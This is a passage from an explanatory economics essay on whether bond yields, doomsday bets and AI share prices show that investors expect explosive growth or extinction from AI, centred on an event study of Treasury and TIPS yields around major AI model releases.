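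He supports this with an imaginary machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the last day gets nothing of value from it. So nobody should pay for it the day before, or the day before that, unless they hope to sell it to a greater fool.

A long-term bond is much like that machine if its payments come due after transformative AI arrives. By Jakob's reasoning, well-informed investors should therefore refuse to hold long-term bonds, which is close to what Chow and colleagues predict. An investor who sells a bond she already owns has no ongoing costs and can spend the proceeds at once. The disagreement is about how far such sales would move the price. If a small group sells and everyone else will buy at nearly the old price, yields hardly change. Moving yields further requires short sellers, who do need a profit they can use.

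Chow and colleagues replied that every bet against a wrong price relies on the price eventually moving, so such objections would rule out all of these bets. Joel Becker, a commenter on Jakob's post, added that anyone who believes transformative AI is coming should expect other people to notice too, and could bet and then tell everyone. These replies work if AI arrives gradually enough for opinion to shift while investors still have years to spend the money, but less well if it arrives suddenly. Chow and colleagues conceded that a market destroyed overnight would never correct itself.

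The reply also leaves out a difference from ordinary bets. Traders who bet against American subprime mortgages before 2008 made money when borrowers stopped paying, without having to persuade anyone. Someone who bets against bonds because she expects extinction can profit only if other people change their minds first, since extinction itself would pay her nothing.

Explosive growth is different because people would survive to spend their profits. Maresca argued in another comment that a person with a quadrillion dollars might still want things that a person with a trillion cannot afford, such as influence or their own galaxy. If profits keep some value afterwards, Jakob's chain of reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Traders who expect rates to rise the day before transformative AI will sell bonds two days before, others will sell three days before, and so on until the price falls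 now. Jakob answered that this conflicts with the argument of Chow and colleagues, because if money keeps its value, people have no reason to save less, and rates should not rise in the first place.

This dilemma arises only at the extremes. In the previous section's example of five years of explosive growth, people ended up about 3.5 times richer than they would otherwise have been, and a dollar was worth 28% as much to them. That cuts a bond's value by 72%, but a trade that returned four times the money at risk would still leave its owner better off. (In Maresca's model, where wealth determines each household's share of the AI economy, extra money just before the change is worth even more.) Some investors therefore have a reason to correct bond prices that ignore rapid growth, though it weakens as the expected growth gets larger.

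Shulman thought the debate over incentives was somewhat beside the point. After talking to investors and reading what they wrote, he judged in 2023 that most of the money in AI shares, and the overwhelming majority in the much larger bond market, belonged to people who did not expect explosive growth soon. If he was right, yields were low mainly because few bondholders expected such growth. His conversations and reading are direct evidence of investors' beliefs, which yields alone cannot provide.

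### Betting on the end of the world

A prediction contract on extinction fails for the same reason. It is worth nothing even to a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 40%, because no one would be alive to collect the payout. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives until 2040, should cost as much as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, because a buyer of either can spend the money only if people are still alive. Its price therefore adds nothing to what interest rates already show.

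Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, but a loan avoids this problem by paying them first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

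Doubling the money in just under 13 years means

(1 + r)^13 = 2, so r ≈ 5.5% a year after inflation.

Part of this return compensates Caplan for waiting. Ten-year TIPS yielded about 0.5% at the time, so $100 in safe bonds would have grown to about $107 by 2030. The remaining five points or so compensate him for the risk that he won't collect because the world ends, Yudkowsky can't or won't pay, or both men forget. Caplan expects to come out ahead if he thinks the chance of being paid is better than 107/200, or 53%. His willingness to bet therefore shows only that he put the combined chance of doom or default below 47%. Caplan himself saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, though he thought even rates that high were much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

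The rate can't be separated into a part for doom and a part for default, because a 4% yearly chance of default and a 1% yearly chance of doom would justify the same terms as the reverse. A reader of Caplan (2017) pointed out that the two risks may also be linked, because Yudkowsky's finances depend partly on his devotion to the cause. Another commenter, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

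Sumner's question makes it hard to learn anything from Yudkowsky's side of the bet. If he could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 5% after inflation, he would owe about $189 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would owe nothing on either the loan or the bet if everyone were dead. The bank would be slightly cheaper whatever he believed about AI. Yudkowsky wrote under the post that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost bets in 2016 on the Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival.

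Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports making a second bet that year on the same two-for-one terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19%. The higher rate isn't a market forecast that doom has become more than three times as likely, because the two men only shortened the wait. Caplan still expects to gain if he thinks repayment is a little more likely than not.

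Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years. But by the earlier calculation, someone who puts the chance at 10% would gain only about $126 a year, which is hardly worth the effort of borrowing.

### Disasters with survivors

Contracts can pay their winners after a catastrophe that leaves people alive and courts working. Andrews and Farboodi similarly distinguish a disaster in which assets continue to pay from one that leaves nobody to receive the payment. Someone who fears that AI will cause a depression, for example, can buy an asset that pays in a depression. Since money is worth most in a slump, she has a strong reason to trade, though the seller must still be solvent when payment is due.

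It is less clear whether investors have reason to hedge against a permanent loss of power to AI systems, because people would survive but might lose their property. Another commenter on Jakob's post doubted that a company or government in total control of the future would bother to trade with investors when it could simply take what they owned. Shulman thought that governments wanting to build advanced AI would have reason to make credible promises to reward whoever supplied computing power and talent, because more of both would make them more likely to succeed sooner and more safely. Investors who trust such promises have a reason to hedge, but those who expect confiscation have as little reason as those who expect extinction.

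Bets on a dramatic change of either kind can work too. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes one with Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will transform the economy but is unsure whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that the world economy has changed drastically enough in at least one year by the end of 2044. Assuming σ is 1, the $5,000 would matter to him about a quarter as much if people had become four times richer, but he could still spend it.

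Because of these different incentives, ordinary-looking bond yields are weaker evidence about whether investors take extinction seriously than about whether they take explosive growth seriously. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it 20% likely that well-informed investors take extinction within 20 years seriously. Few of those investors could profit by trading on that belief, so suppose yields would look ordinary 90% of the time even if they held it. Seeing ordinary yields then lowers the 20% only to about 18%. Investors who expect explosive growth have more to gain from trading on it, so suppose yields would look ordinary only 50% of the time if investors took that seriously. Starting again from 20%, the observer's estimate falls to about 11%. The 90% and 50% are guesses, and the 50% should be higher if, as Shulman reported, investors who expect rapid growth prefer shares to bets against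 bonds.

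## Bond yields around AI model releases

The level of bond yields is weak evidence about AI because inflation, monetary policy and much else affect it. Changes in yields in weeks when investors learn something new about AI should be more informative, so Andrews and Farboodi ran an event study of US government bonds around the release of major AI models. They preferred bonds to shares because a safe bond pays a fixed amount, so only the stochastic discount factor can move its price, while a share price also moves with the company's expected profits. Long-term yields fell around the releases. According to the Ramsey rule, they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

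### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates, from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi included the major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four laboratories most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each.

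Andrews and Farboodi use windows of 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) on either side of each release, whereas event studies often look at a day or two. News about a model can leak before its release, and investors may need time to work out what it means. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026), a follow-up to their study, gives an example of each. Prices on a prediction market about the release date of GPT-5 began to move four days before OpenAI released it. Nvidia's shares slumped on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the model that commentators blamed for the fall.

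Windows this long overlap. On an average trading day in 2025, nearly four of the 61-day windows were open at once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so 7 August is day 2 for one release and day 0 for the other. The study treats the change in yields on that day as the sum of the two typical responses. In general, the change on day t is

Δy(t) = Σ α(t − τ) + ε(t),

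where τ is the date of a release, α(j) is the typical change j days after a release, and the sum covers every release whose window includes day t. Everything else that moves yields goes into ε. A regression estimates each α, and adding them up from the start of the window to the end gives the total response to a release. This assumes that every release has the same effect, which is unlikely if some impress investors and others disappoint them.

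In the simple averages, yields on ordinary US government bonds fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. TIPS yields fell too. In the regression, yields show little unusual movement until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when they start to drop.

Many other things moved bond yields in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how easily chance could produce such a pattern. In the first test, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random release dates, keeping the number in each year the same. This assumes that laboratories release models at random times within a year. In the second test, they kept the real dates and shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories hurrying out a model when a rival releases one, but it assumes that daily changes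 in yields behave in much the same way throughout. The second test also needs data from long after each release, so it could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve yields, seven on ordinary bonds and five on TIPS. With that many tests, one yield may look unusual by luck. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme of the twelve changes with the most extreme change in each simulated case. The table gives the resulting p-values, where 0.04 means that a result this extreme would occur at most 4% of the time if releases had no effect.

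| Releases | Random dates, 15-day windows | Random dates, 30-day windows | Shifted yields, 15-day windows | Shifted yields, 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the AI forecast forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four tests is significant at the 5% level. The corrections also don't account for the choice between two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for this raises it from 0.039 to 0.078. Without the split in the lower rows, this evidence would only be suggestive.

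### Good news and bad news about AI

To separate impressive releases from disappointing ones, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. More than 1,900 people have given forecasts. If the median forecast moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of a release, Andrews and Farboodi counted the release as good news about the pace of progress, and otherwise as bad news.

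Almost all of the fall in yields came around the 17 good-news releases, and three of the four tests for that group are significant at the 5% level after correction. Yields did not move unusually around the 13 bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi also compared the releases' ranking by change in the forecast with their ranking by change in yields. Over the 15-day windows, the correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value for all the yields together was 0.003. Over the 30-day windows, that p-value was 0.441, so the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

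This pattern is the study's best argument against coincidence, because it's hard to see why unrelated news would push yields down mainly when a new model impressed forecasters. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ, and 13 releases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Björkegren, using a larger set of models, found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast forward and those that pushed it back.

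Yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases were still mildly encouraging. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around good-news releases and 0.5 points around bad-news ones. But forecasters had put that probability above 95% by autumn 2023, which left little room for it to rise, so the comparison depends almost entirely on releases from 2022 and 2023.

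Other news could also have moved yields around the releases. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a banking scare tends to push investors into government bonds. Leaving out any single date, including that one, changes the results little. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates makes the good-news result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. The result for long-term bonds holds after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also holds when Andrews and Farboodi draw the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, technology conferences or bond auctions.

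These checks cannot rule out every other cause of yield changes over a window of 61 trading days. In an earlier version, Andrews and Farboodi ended their sample at the end of 2024, partly to avoid the tariff announcements of 2025, but more than half of their dates now come from 2025. It is somewhat reassuring that good-news releases are still associated with lower yields in each of three periods (up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025), though 2024 has only three such releases.

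### The chance that money becomes worthless

In the simplest model, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or think extinction or extreme abundance is less likely. A change in the chance of either outcome moves the prices of all payments due on the same date by the same proportion, so comparing two kinds of bond can show whether anything else changed. Andrews and Farboodi compared Treasury bonds with TIPS that make a single payment on the same date.

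Suppose a 20-year Treasury bond costs 40 cents and the matching TIPS 60 cents, and investors lower the chance that money becomes worthless within 20 years from 10% to 5%. The chance that the payment will be worth something rises from 90% to 95%, so both prices rise by 5.6%, to about 42.2 and 63.3 cents. The Treasury still costs two-thirds as much as the TIPS. A change in this ratio must therefore have another cause, such as a change in expected inflation, which affects only the bond that pays a fixed number of dollars.

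Around the releases the ratio rose for longer bonds, so ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they can strongly reject the idea that only the chance of an extreme outcome changed. That sounds a little too confident, because the result is marginally significant for nine-year bonds, though it strengthens for longer ones. The rise suggests that investors expected lower long-run inflation. That can't be the whole explanation, because yields also fell on TIPS, which protect against inflation. The test doesn't show whether the chance of extinction or abundance fell along with expected inflation.

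### How much beliefs would have to change

Andrews and Farboodi used a simplified model to work out how much investors' beliefs must have changed if lower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome explains the fall. They looked at forward rates, the yearly interest rates that today's bond prices imply for a period in the future. For the period from year 10 to a later year h, the model gives approximately

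change in forward rate = Δδ + γΔg − (γ²/2)(h − 10)ΔVar.

Here δ is the yearly chance that money becomes worthless, g is expected yearly growth, γ is relative risk aversion (the same as 1/σ in the Ramsey rule) and Var measures uncertainty about growth. A change in δ or g moves all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty would move the later rates more, tilting the curve, because an error in the growth rate compounds.

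The average release lowered TIPS forward rates by about 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates, and the drop was nearly the same across maturities. If investors changed their minds only about extreme outcomes, their estimate of the yearly chance of one fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. If they changed their minds only about growth, and γ is 2, the growth they expected fell by 0.049 percentage points a year per release. Both beliefs may have changed, but greater uncertainty about economy-wide growth appears to explain little of the drop.

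Over 30 releases, the falls in expected growth would add up to 1.47 points, more than the entire 1% growth per person that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish treated as normal. Alternatively, the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance would have fallen by 2.93 points. Because a probability can't fall below zero, bond investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% over the decade starting ten years ahead. They would then have dropped much of that belief during three years of rapid progress in AI.

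Adding up the effects of the releases assumes that beliefs never moved back between them. Investors who expect a steady flow of new models might become less impressed in quiet weeks, and Björkegren notes that news between releases could also have changed beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. The model assumes that people can insure against every risk and share it fully, so that one representative investor stands for everyone. It also treats growth from AI as independent of the date of an extreme outcome, although more powerful AI would probably raise growth and bring that date closer.

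The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* gave this model a larger role. It covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 from five laboratories, including DeepSeek. The average release implied a drop of 0.208 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, about twice the later figure. According to the abstract, the falls in yields corresponded to lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution answered the title question with "No" and reproduced the abstract below it.

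The answer "No" went further than the paper, since it follows only if the simple model is right about what a fall in yields means. The paper's introduction had already argued that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moved the prices of bonds unrelated to AI. The 2026 abstract ends with a cautious version of this conclusion and no longer mentions lower expected growth, which the paper now treats as one of several explanations for the fall in yields. The evidence still doesn't support the idea that bond investors were preparing for explosive growth in the way the Ramsey rule describes.

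### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the 2025 version were closed, meaning the companies kept the trained parameters, or weights, secret. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The combined set has 47 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and 23 of them are open.

Over windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed models (p ≤ 0.01) and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones (p = 0.04 to 0.08). TIPS yields moved less, falling by 7 to 10 points around closed models and rising by 7 to 9 around open ones, and some of these changes are not significant at the 10% level. Pooling all 47 models gives an effect close to zero, so the very large cumulative changes in belief may come from leaving out half of the releases.

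If investors thought that better AI in itself would slow growth, open models should have lowered yields too. Open models tend to be weaker, and Chinese laboratories release more of them, so Björkegren checked whether these differences explained the contrast. Neither a model's score on Arena nor its distance from the best model at the time made a consistent difference. Chinese and other open models had similar effects on yields. Forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases.

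The contrast between open and closed releases is better supported than the rise in yields around open releases, which some of Björkegren's tests cannot distinguish from the general trend. But the contrast depends on which models count as important. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around good-news releases, though with weaker statistical support. Nobody had a strong reason beforehand to expect yields to move in opposite directions around open and closed releases, so this finding needs to be confirmed with later releases.

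### Three-day windows

Christensen and Rudebusch criticise the long windows because unrelated economic news can distort the results in either direction. They use three-day windows, on the assumption that investors with money at stake quickly work out what news means. Their 26 release dates run to September 2025. They moved the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, the date in Google's records. Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 paper still uses the January date, though their results don't depend on any single date.

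Yields still fell in these narrow windows. In the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use, the neutral rate rose by 96 to 147 basis points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but it fell by a total of 23 to 35 points within the AI windows. The decline is significant at the 10% level in three of the four models and at the 5% level in one.

The models also separate the short-term rates investors expect from the extra yield they demand for holding long-term bonds. The neutral rate here is the expected real short-term rate five to ten years ahead. The TIPS yield for the same period fell by about 63 basis points in total over the 75 days in the AI windows. Lower expected rates account for between a third and a little over half of that fall. The rest reflects lower compensation for risk or for holding bonds that are harder to sell, which a change in expected growth would not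 directly explain.

Similar falls appear around other events. In the three days around Federal Reserve meetings, the estimated neutral rate fell by 6 to 39 basis points from its low point, with an average fall of 23, compared with 28 around AI releases. Yields rose on most other days, so a fall in a selected set of windows is less striking than it first appears. Christensen and Rudebusch report that saving rates and professional forecasts of inflation don't point to any particular explanation. They can be more confident that AI releases did not cause the rise in the neutral rate than that AI was pushing it down.

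### Growth that bypasses bond buyers

Yields could fall on good news about AI if the people who buy bonds expect to lose from it. Andrews and Farboodi give this as the reason faster growth comes with lower safe interest rates in Maresca's second model, the one described on Marginal Revolution. People who own shares in AI companies collect most of the gains, while other people depend on wages that may fall. If the people who depend on wages set the price of safe bonds, their worries about wages determine the yield.

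This would make the size of the implied change in beliefs more plausible. A fall of 1.47 points in expected growth is hard to believe for the whole economy, but a worker who fears replacement might well expect to consume less in the future. It could also explain Björkegren's contrast, if investors think that closed models concentrate profits in a few companies while open ones spread the gains more widely.

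The share prices in the study give little support to the idea that a release makes shareholders richer at the expense of everyone else. One might expect shares to rise around such a release, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did on random dates. Maresca's model can partly account for this, because the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, which would hold prices down. The size of the change in yields is harder to explain. Maresca finds only a muted effect on yields even with very fast adoption of AI, so a single new model should hardly move them by ten basis points.

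### More saving by the rich

Rich households save a larger part of their income than poor ones. If AI profits go mainly to the rich, total saving rises, and some of the money goes into safe bonds, which pushes their yields down. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect lower consumption. Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, for a model of this kind, in which the owners of capital value wealth for its own sake. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate R is

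R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. With ρ at 4%, the rate is 4% if θ is zero and 2% if θW is 1. AI increases W by shifting income from workers to owners, so it eventually lowers the rate.

Caballero's mechanism has the wrong timing to explain a fall in yields between 2022 and 2025. His January 2026 abstract emphasised that growing wealth lowers the return that owners require, but the June version separates the boom from what follows. While companies are building data centres, owners cut back their consumption to pay for them and expect to consume more later, which raises the interest rate, as in the Ramsey rule. The lower rate comes after enough capital is in place, and it never comes if investors lose their optimism too early.

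Long-term bonds could still gain if investors looked ahead to that later stage, but then short-term yields should have risen, or at least fallen less than long-term ones. Andrews and Farboodi found instead that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases. The June version of Caballero's model therefore fits the data poorly, though rich investors who already feel wealthier because of AI could still be buying more bonds.

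### Safer government debt

A third possibility is that good news about AI makes the US government a safer borrower. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises at least as fast, while most government spending hardly changes. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care for the elderly, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which benefits people who own government debt.

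Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt, about $32 trillion, by $1.3 trillion. Nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced this in. Around the 17 releases they studied, ten-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window. By their figures, a rise in expected growth of only about 0.01 points per release would explain that fall. This is far more believable than the losses of growth in the simple model, and it is the direction one would expect from good news.

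The $1.3 trillion estimate assumes, as the budget office does, that interest rates rise with growth. If rates stayed the same, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. The gain also depends on the government keeping the extra revenue. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and soon used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors saw the US government as a safer borrower. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, and its price should fall when default becomes less likely. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt barely changed around the releases, although five-year bond yields fell. Swap prices are an incomplete measure of the government's safety, because a government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce its debts without defaulting, and the swap doesn't pay for inflation. The calculation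 on The Two Cents attributes the predicted fall in yields to lower expected inflation, lower compensation for holding long-term bonds and the greater convenience of government debt, so it doesn't require swap prices to fall.

Corporate bonds provide a better test. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around good-news releases. But corporate yields also fell, and the gap narrowed slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. It widened around bad-news releases. AI news may also change the risk of lending to companies, which makes the comparison less clear. Kung, Lustig and Paron did find a tiny increase in the gap for the safest corporate bonds.

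Two other findings count against safer government debt as the full explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that safer debt works through the extra yield on long-term bonds and the convenience of owning Treasuries, so it should not change the neutral rate, yet their estimates of that rate fell. Open-weight models also make companies more productive, which should help the budget, but yields rose around their release. Safer debt could still account for part of the fall in nominal yields. Lower expected inflation would also fit the rise in the Treasury-to-TIPS price ratio.

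Fear of a survivable disaster would also push investors towards safe bonds. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses a related fear to explain high AI share prices. None of these mechanisms by itself predicts that yields fall after good news and stay unchanged after bad news.

### Borrowing to build data centres

AI can also raise yields through companies' borrowing. Technology companies including Meta and Oracle borrowed $250 billion on debt markets between January and early June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts attributed the jump in 30-year Treasury yields in May to this borrowing, inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. A Dallas Fed analysis (2026) put expected AI-related borrowing by financially strong companies at around $300 billion for the year, which could add about an eighth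 as much interest-rate risk for investors to absorb as the government's own borrowing. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that weaker housing investment is offsetting data centres' effect on interest rates for now.

The scale of this spending may reflect what companies expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) combine it with industry forecasts and the value of the stock market, and estimate expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a large risk. In their model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the risk makes people want to save more, which offsets most of the effect of growth. An increase that small could easily coexist with falls of a few basis points around model releases. Companies announce spending plans and sell bonds on many other dates, so studies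 of release dates would largely miss the upward pressure on yields from their borrowing.

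## What stock valuations say about AI

Unlike a government bond, a share pays dividends that depend on the company's profits, and AI could change both those profits and the value investors place on future money. A high share price may therefore mean that investors hope for large profits or that they will accept low returns. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) estimates that AI-related companies added roughly $27 trillion in market value between late 2022 and July 2026, most of a year's US output. If shares are valued at 20 times yearly profits, that gain would require about $1.35 trillion of extra profit a year, or around 4% of US output. AI could produce profits on that scale without being transformative.

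Some of the $27 trillion may be unrelated to AI. A reader made this point about the chipmaker Nvidia, then worth about $400 billion, in response to a post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that argued against using share prices. Nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth without an AI boom.

### Growth enters the price twice

Suppose a company's dividends grow at a rate g for ever and investors require a yearly return r. Adding up all the future dividends, each discounted at r, gives a price-dividend ratio (the share price divided by the yearly dividend) of

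price-dividend ratio = 1/(r − g).

If dividends carry no risk and grow as fast as consumption, the Ramsey rule gives the required return as r = ρ + g/σ. Substituting this for r gives

price-dividend ratio = 1/(ρ + (1/σ − 1)g).

Faster growth raises future dividends, which pushes the share price up. It also makes investors richer in the future, so they value those dividends less. Whether the price rises or falls overall depends on σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The table assumes that ρ is 3% and compares growth of 2% with growth of 5%.

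| σ | Real interest rate, 2% growth | Real interest rate, 5% growth | Price-dividend ratio, 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 20 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 4% | 5.5% | 50 | 200 |

The interest rate rises in every row, but the price-dividend ratio can fall by more than a third, stay the same or quadruple. With σ at 0.5, investors who expected growth of 30% forever would pay only about three times a share's annual dividend. With σ at 2, the ratio becomes infinite once growth reaches 6%, because dividends then grow at the same rate at which investors discount them.

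Economists disagree about which row is right. Macroeconomists often set σ below 1 and financial economists usually set it above 1, according to Chow and colleagues. They also cite an estimate of 0.1 from people's choices of mortgage, which would make share prices fall steeply on news of faster growth. (Their 2023 paper gives the general condition the wrong way round, stating that growth lowers share prices when σ is above 1. The formula and their own example both require σ below 1.)

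### Extinction, taxes and competitors

The possibility of extinction makes share prices even harder to interpret. A yearly chance δ that everyone dies adds δ to the required return, as it does for a bond. Suppose σ is 2 and AI leads investors to raise their growth forecast from 2% to 4%, but also to expect a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The price-dividend ratio would be 50 both before the change, 1/(0.03 − 0.01), and after it, 1/(0.04 − 0.02). Share prices would not reflect the change in beliefs, while the real interest rate would rise from 4% to 6%. Expecting faster growth and expecting extinction both raise interest rates, which is the main reason Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices.

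Shareholders may also miss out on the profits from an AI that works well and harms nobody. When Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, and other laboratories might have signed a "Windfall Clause", a promise to give away profits above some threshold. Governments might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or try to. If investors expected an unlisted company to build it, an index of listed companies might not rise.

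Microsoft's investment in OpenAI shows how hard it is to trace even a known link between a listed company and a private one. Before the deal closed, a commenter on the post calculated that it could add about $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's value. The commenter took a rumoured limit of $105 billion on Microsoft's revenue from the deal and multiplied it by ten, because Microsoft traded at about ten times its yearly revenue, but still expected only a small rise in the share price. Another commenter pointed out that the $105 billion would arrive over several years. Spread over ten years, it would add only about 6% by the same method. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% on the official announcement, which was within the normal daily range, and investors had probably expected the deal.

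Competition can also pass the gains from AI to customers. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek released a strong model that seemed to have cost much less than American ones. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to Nusca (2025) in *DeepSeek*. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* attributes the fall to fears of competition. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, but the news site Hutch Post reported that most US shares rose that day. According to Morningstar's *AI stock rout*, Apple gained 3.3%, while utility companies, which investors had bought partly because data centres need so much power, lost 3.6%.

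Cheaper AI benefits anyone who wants to use it. When Nvidia's shares fell on news of cheaper AI, investors probably expected AI companies to keep less of the money, rather than having lost faith in AI itself. One day's trading can't show how much of the gain they expected other companies to receive.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

Investors might also pay a lot for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this possibility in the July 2026 version of *Hedging the Singularity*. In the model, a sudden leap in AI, which the paper calls a singularity, has a small chance of happening each year. Total consumption then jumps by 50%, but ordinary households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The rest goes to owners of private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet, which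 households cannot buy.

Households can buy shares in listed AI companies. In the model, these companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Because total dividends also grow by 50%, AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends become only 1.2 times as large. With a relative risk aversion of four, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. To such a household, the dividends on AI shares therefore become about ten times as valuable, while those on other shares become less than four times as valuable.

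The table gives some of the resulting price-dividend ratios. With no chance of a singularity, all shares would trade at about 9.5 times dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% of singularities kill everyone | Other shares, 20% of singularities kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
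| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In this model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends, because investors buy them as insurance against losing their income. Extinction risk narrows the gap because only survivors can collect. If one singularity in five kills everyone, households receive the larger dividends in only four out of five. AI shares therefore become more expensive when investors fear losing their income more, and cheaper when they fear extinction more.

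The result depends on households being unable to buy the private capital. If they could, they would insure themselves directly, and most of the gap would disappear. The model also does not explain why the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026. As evidence, Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that higher earnings explain part of the difference. Fear of losing income could instead lower share prices by making investors demand a much higher return on shares, as in Maresca's second model.

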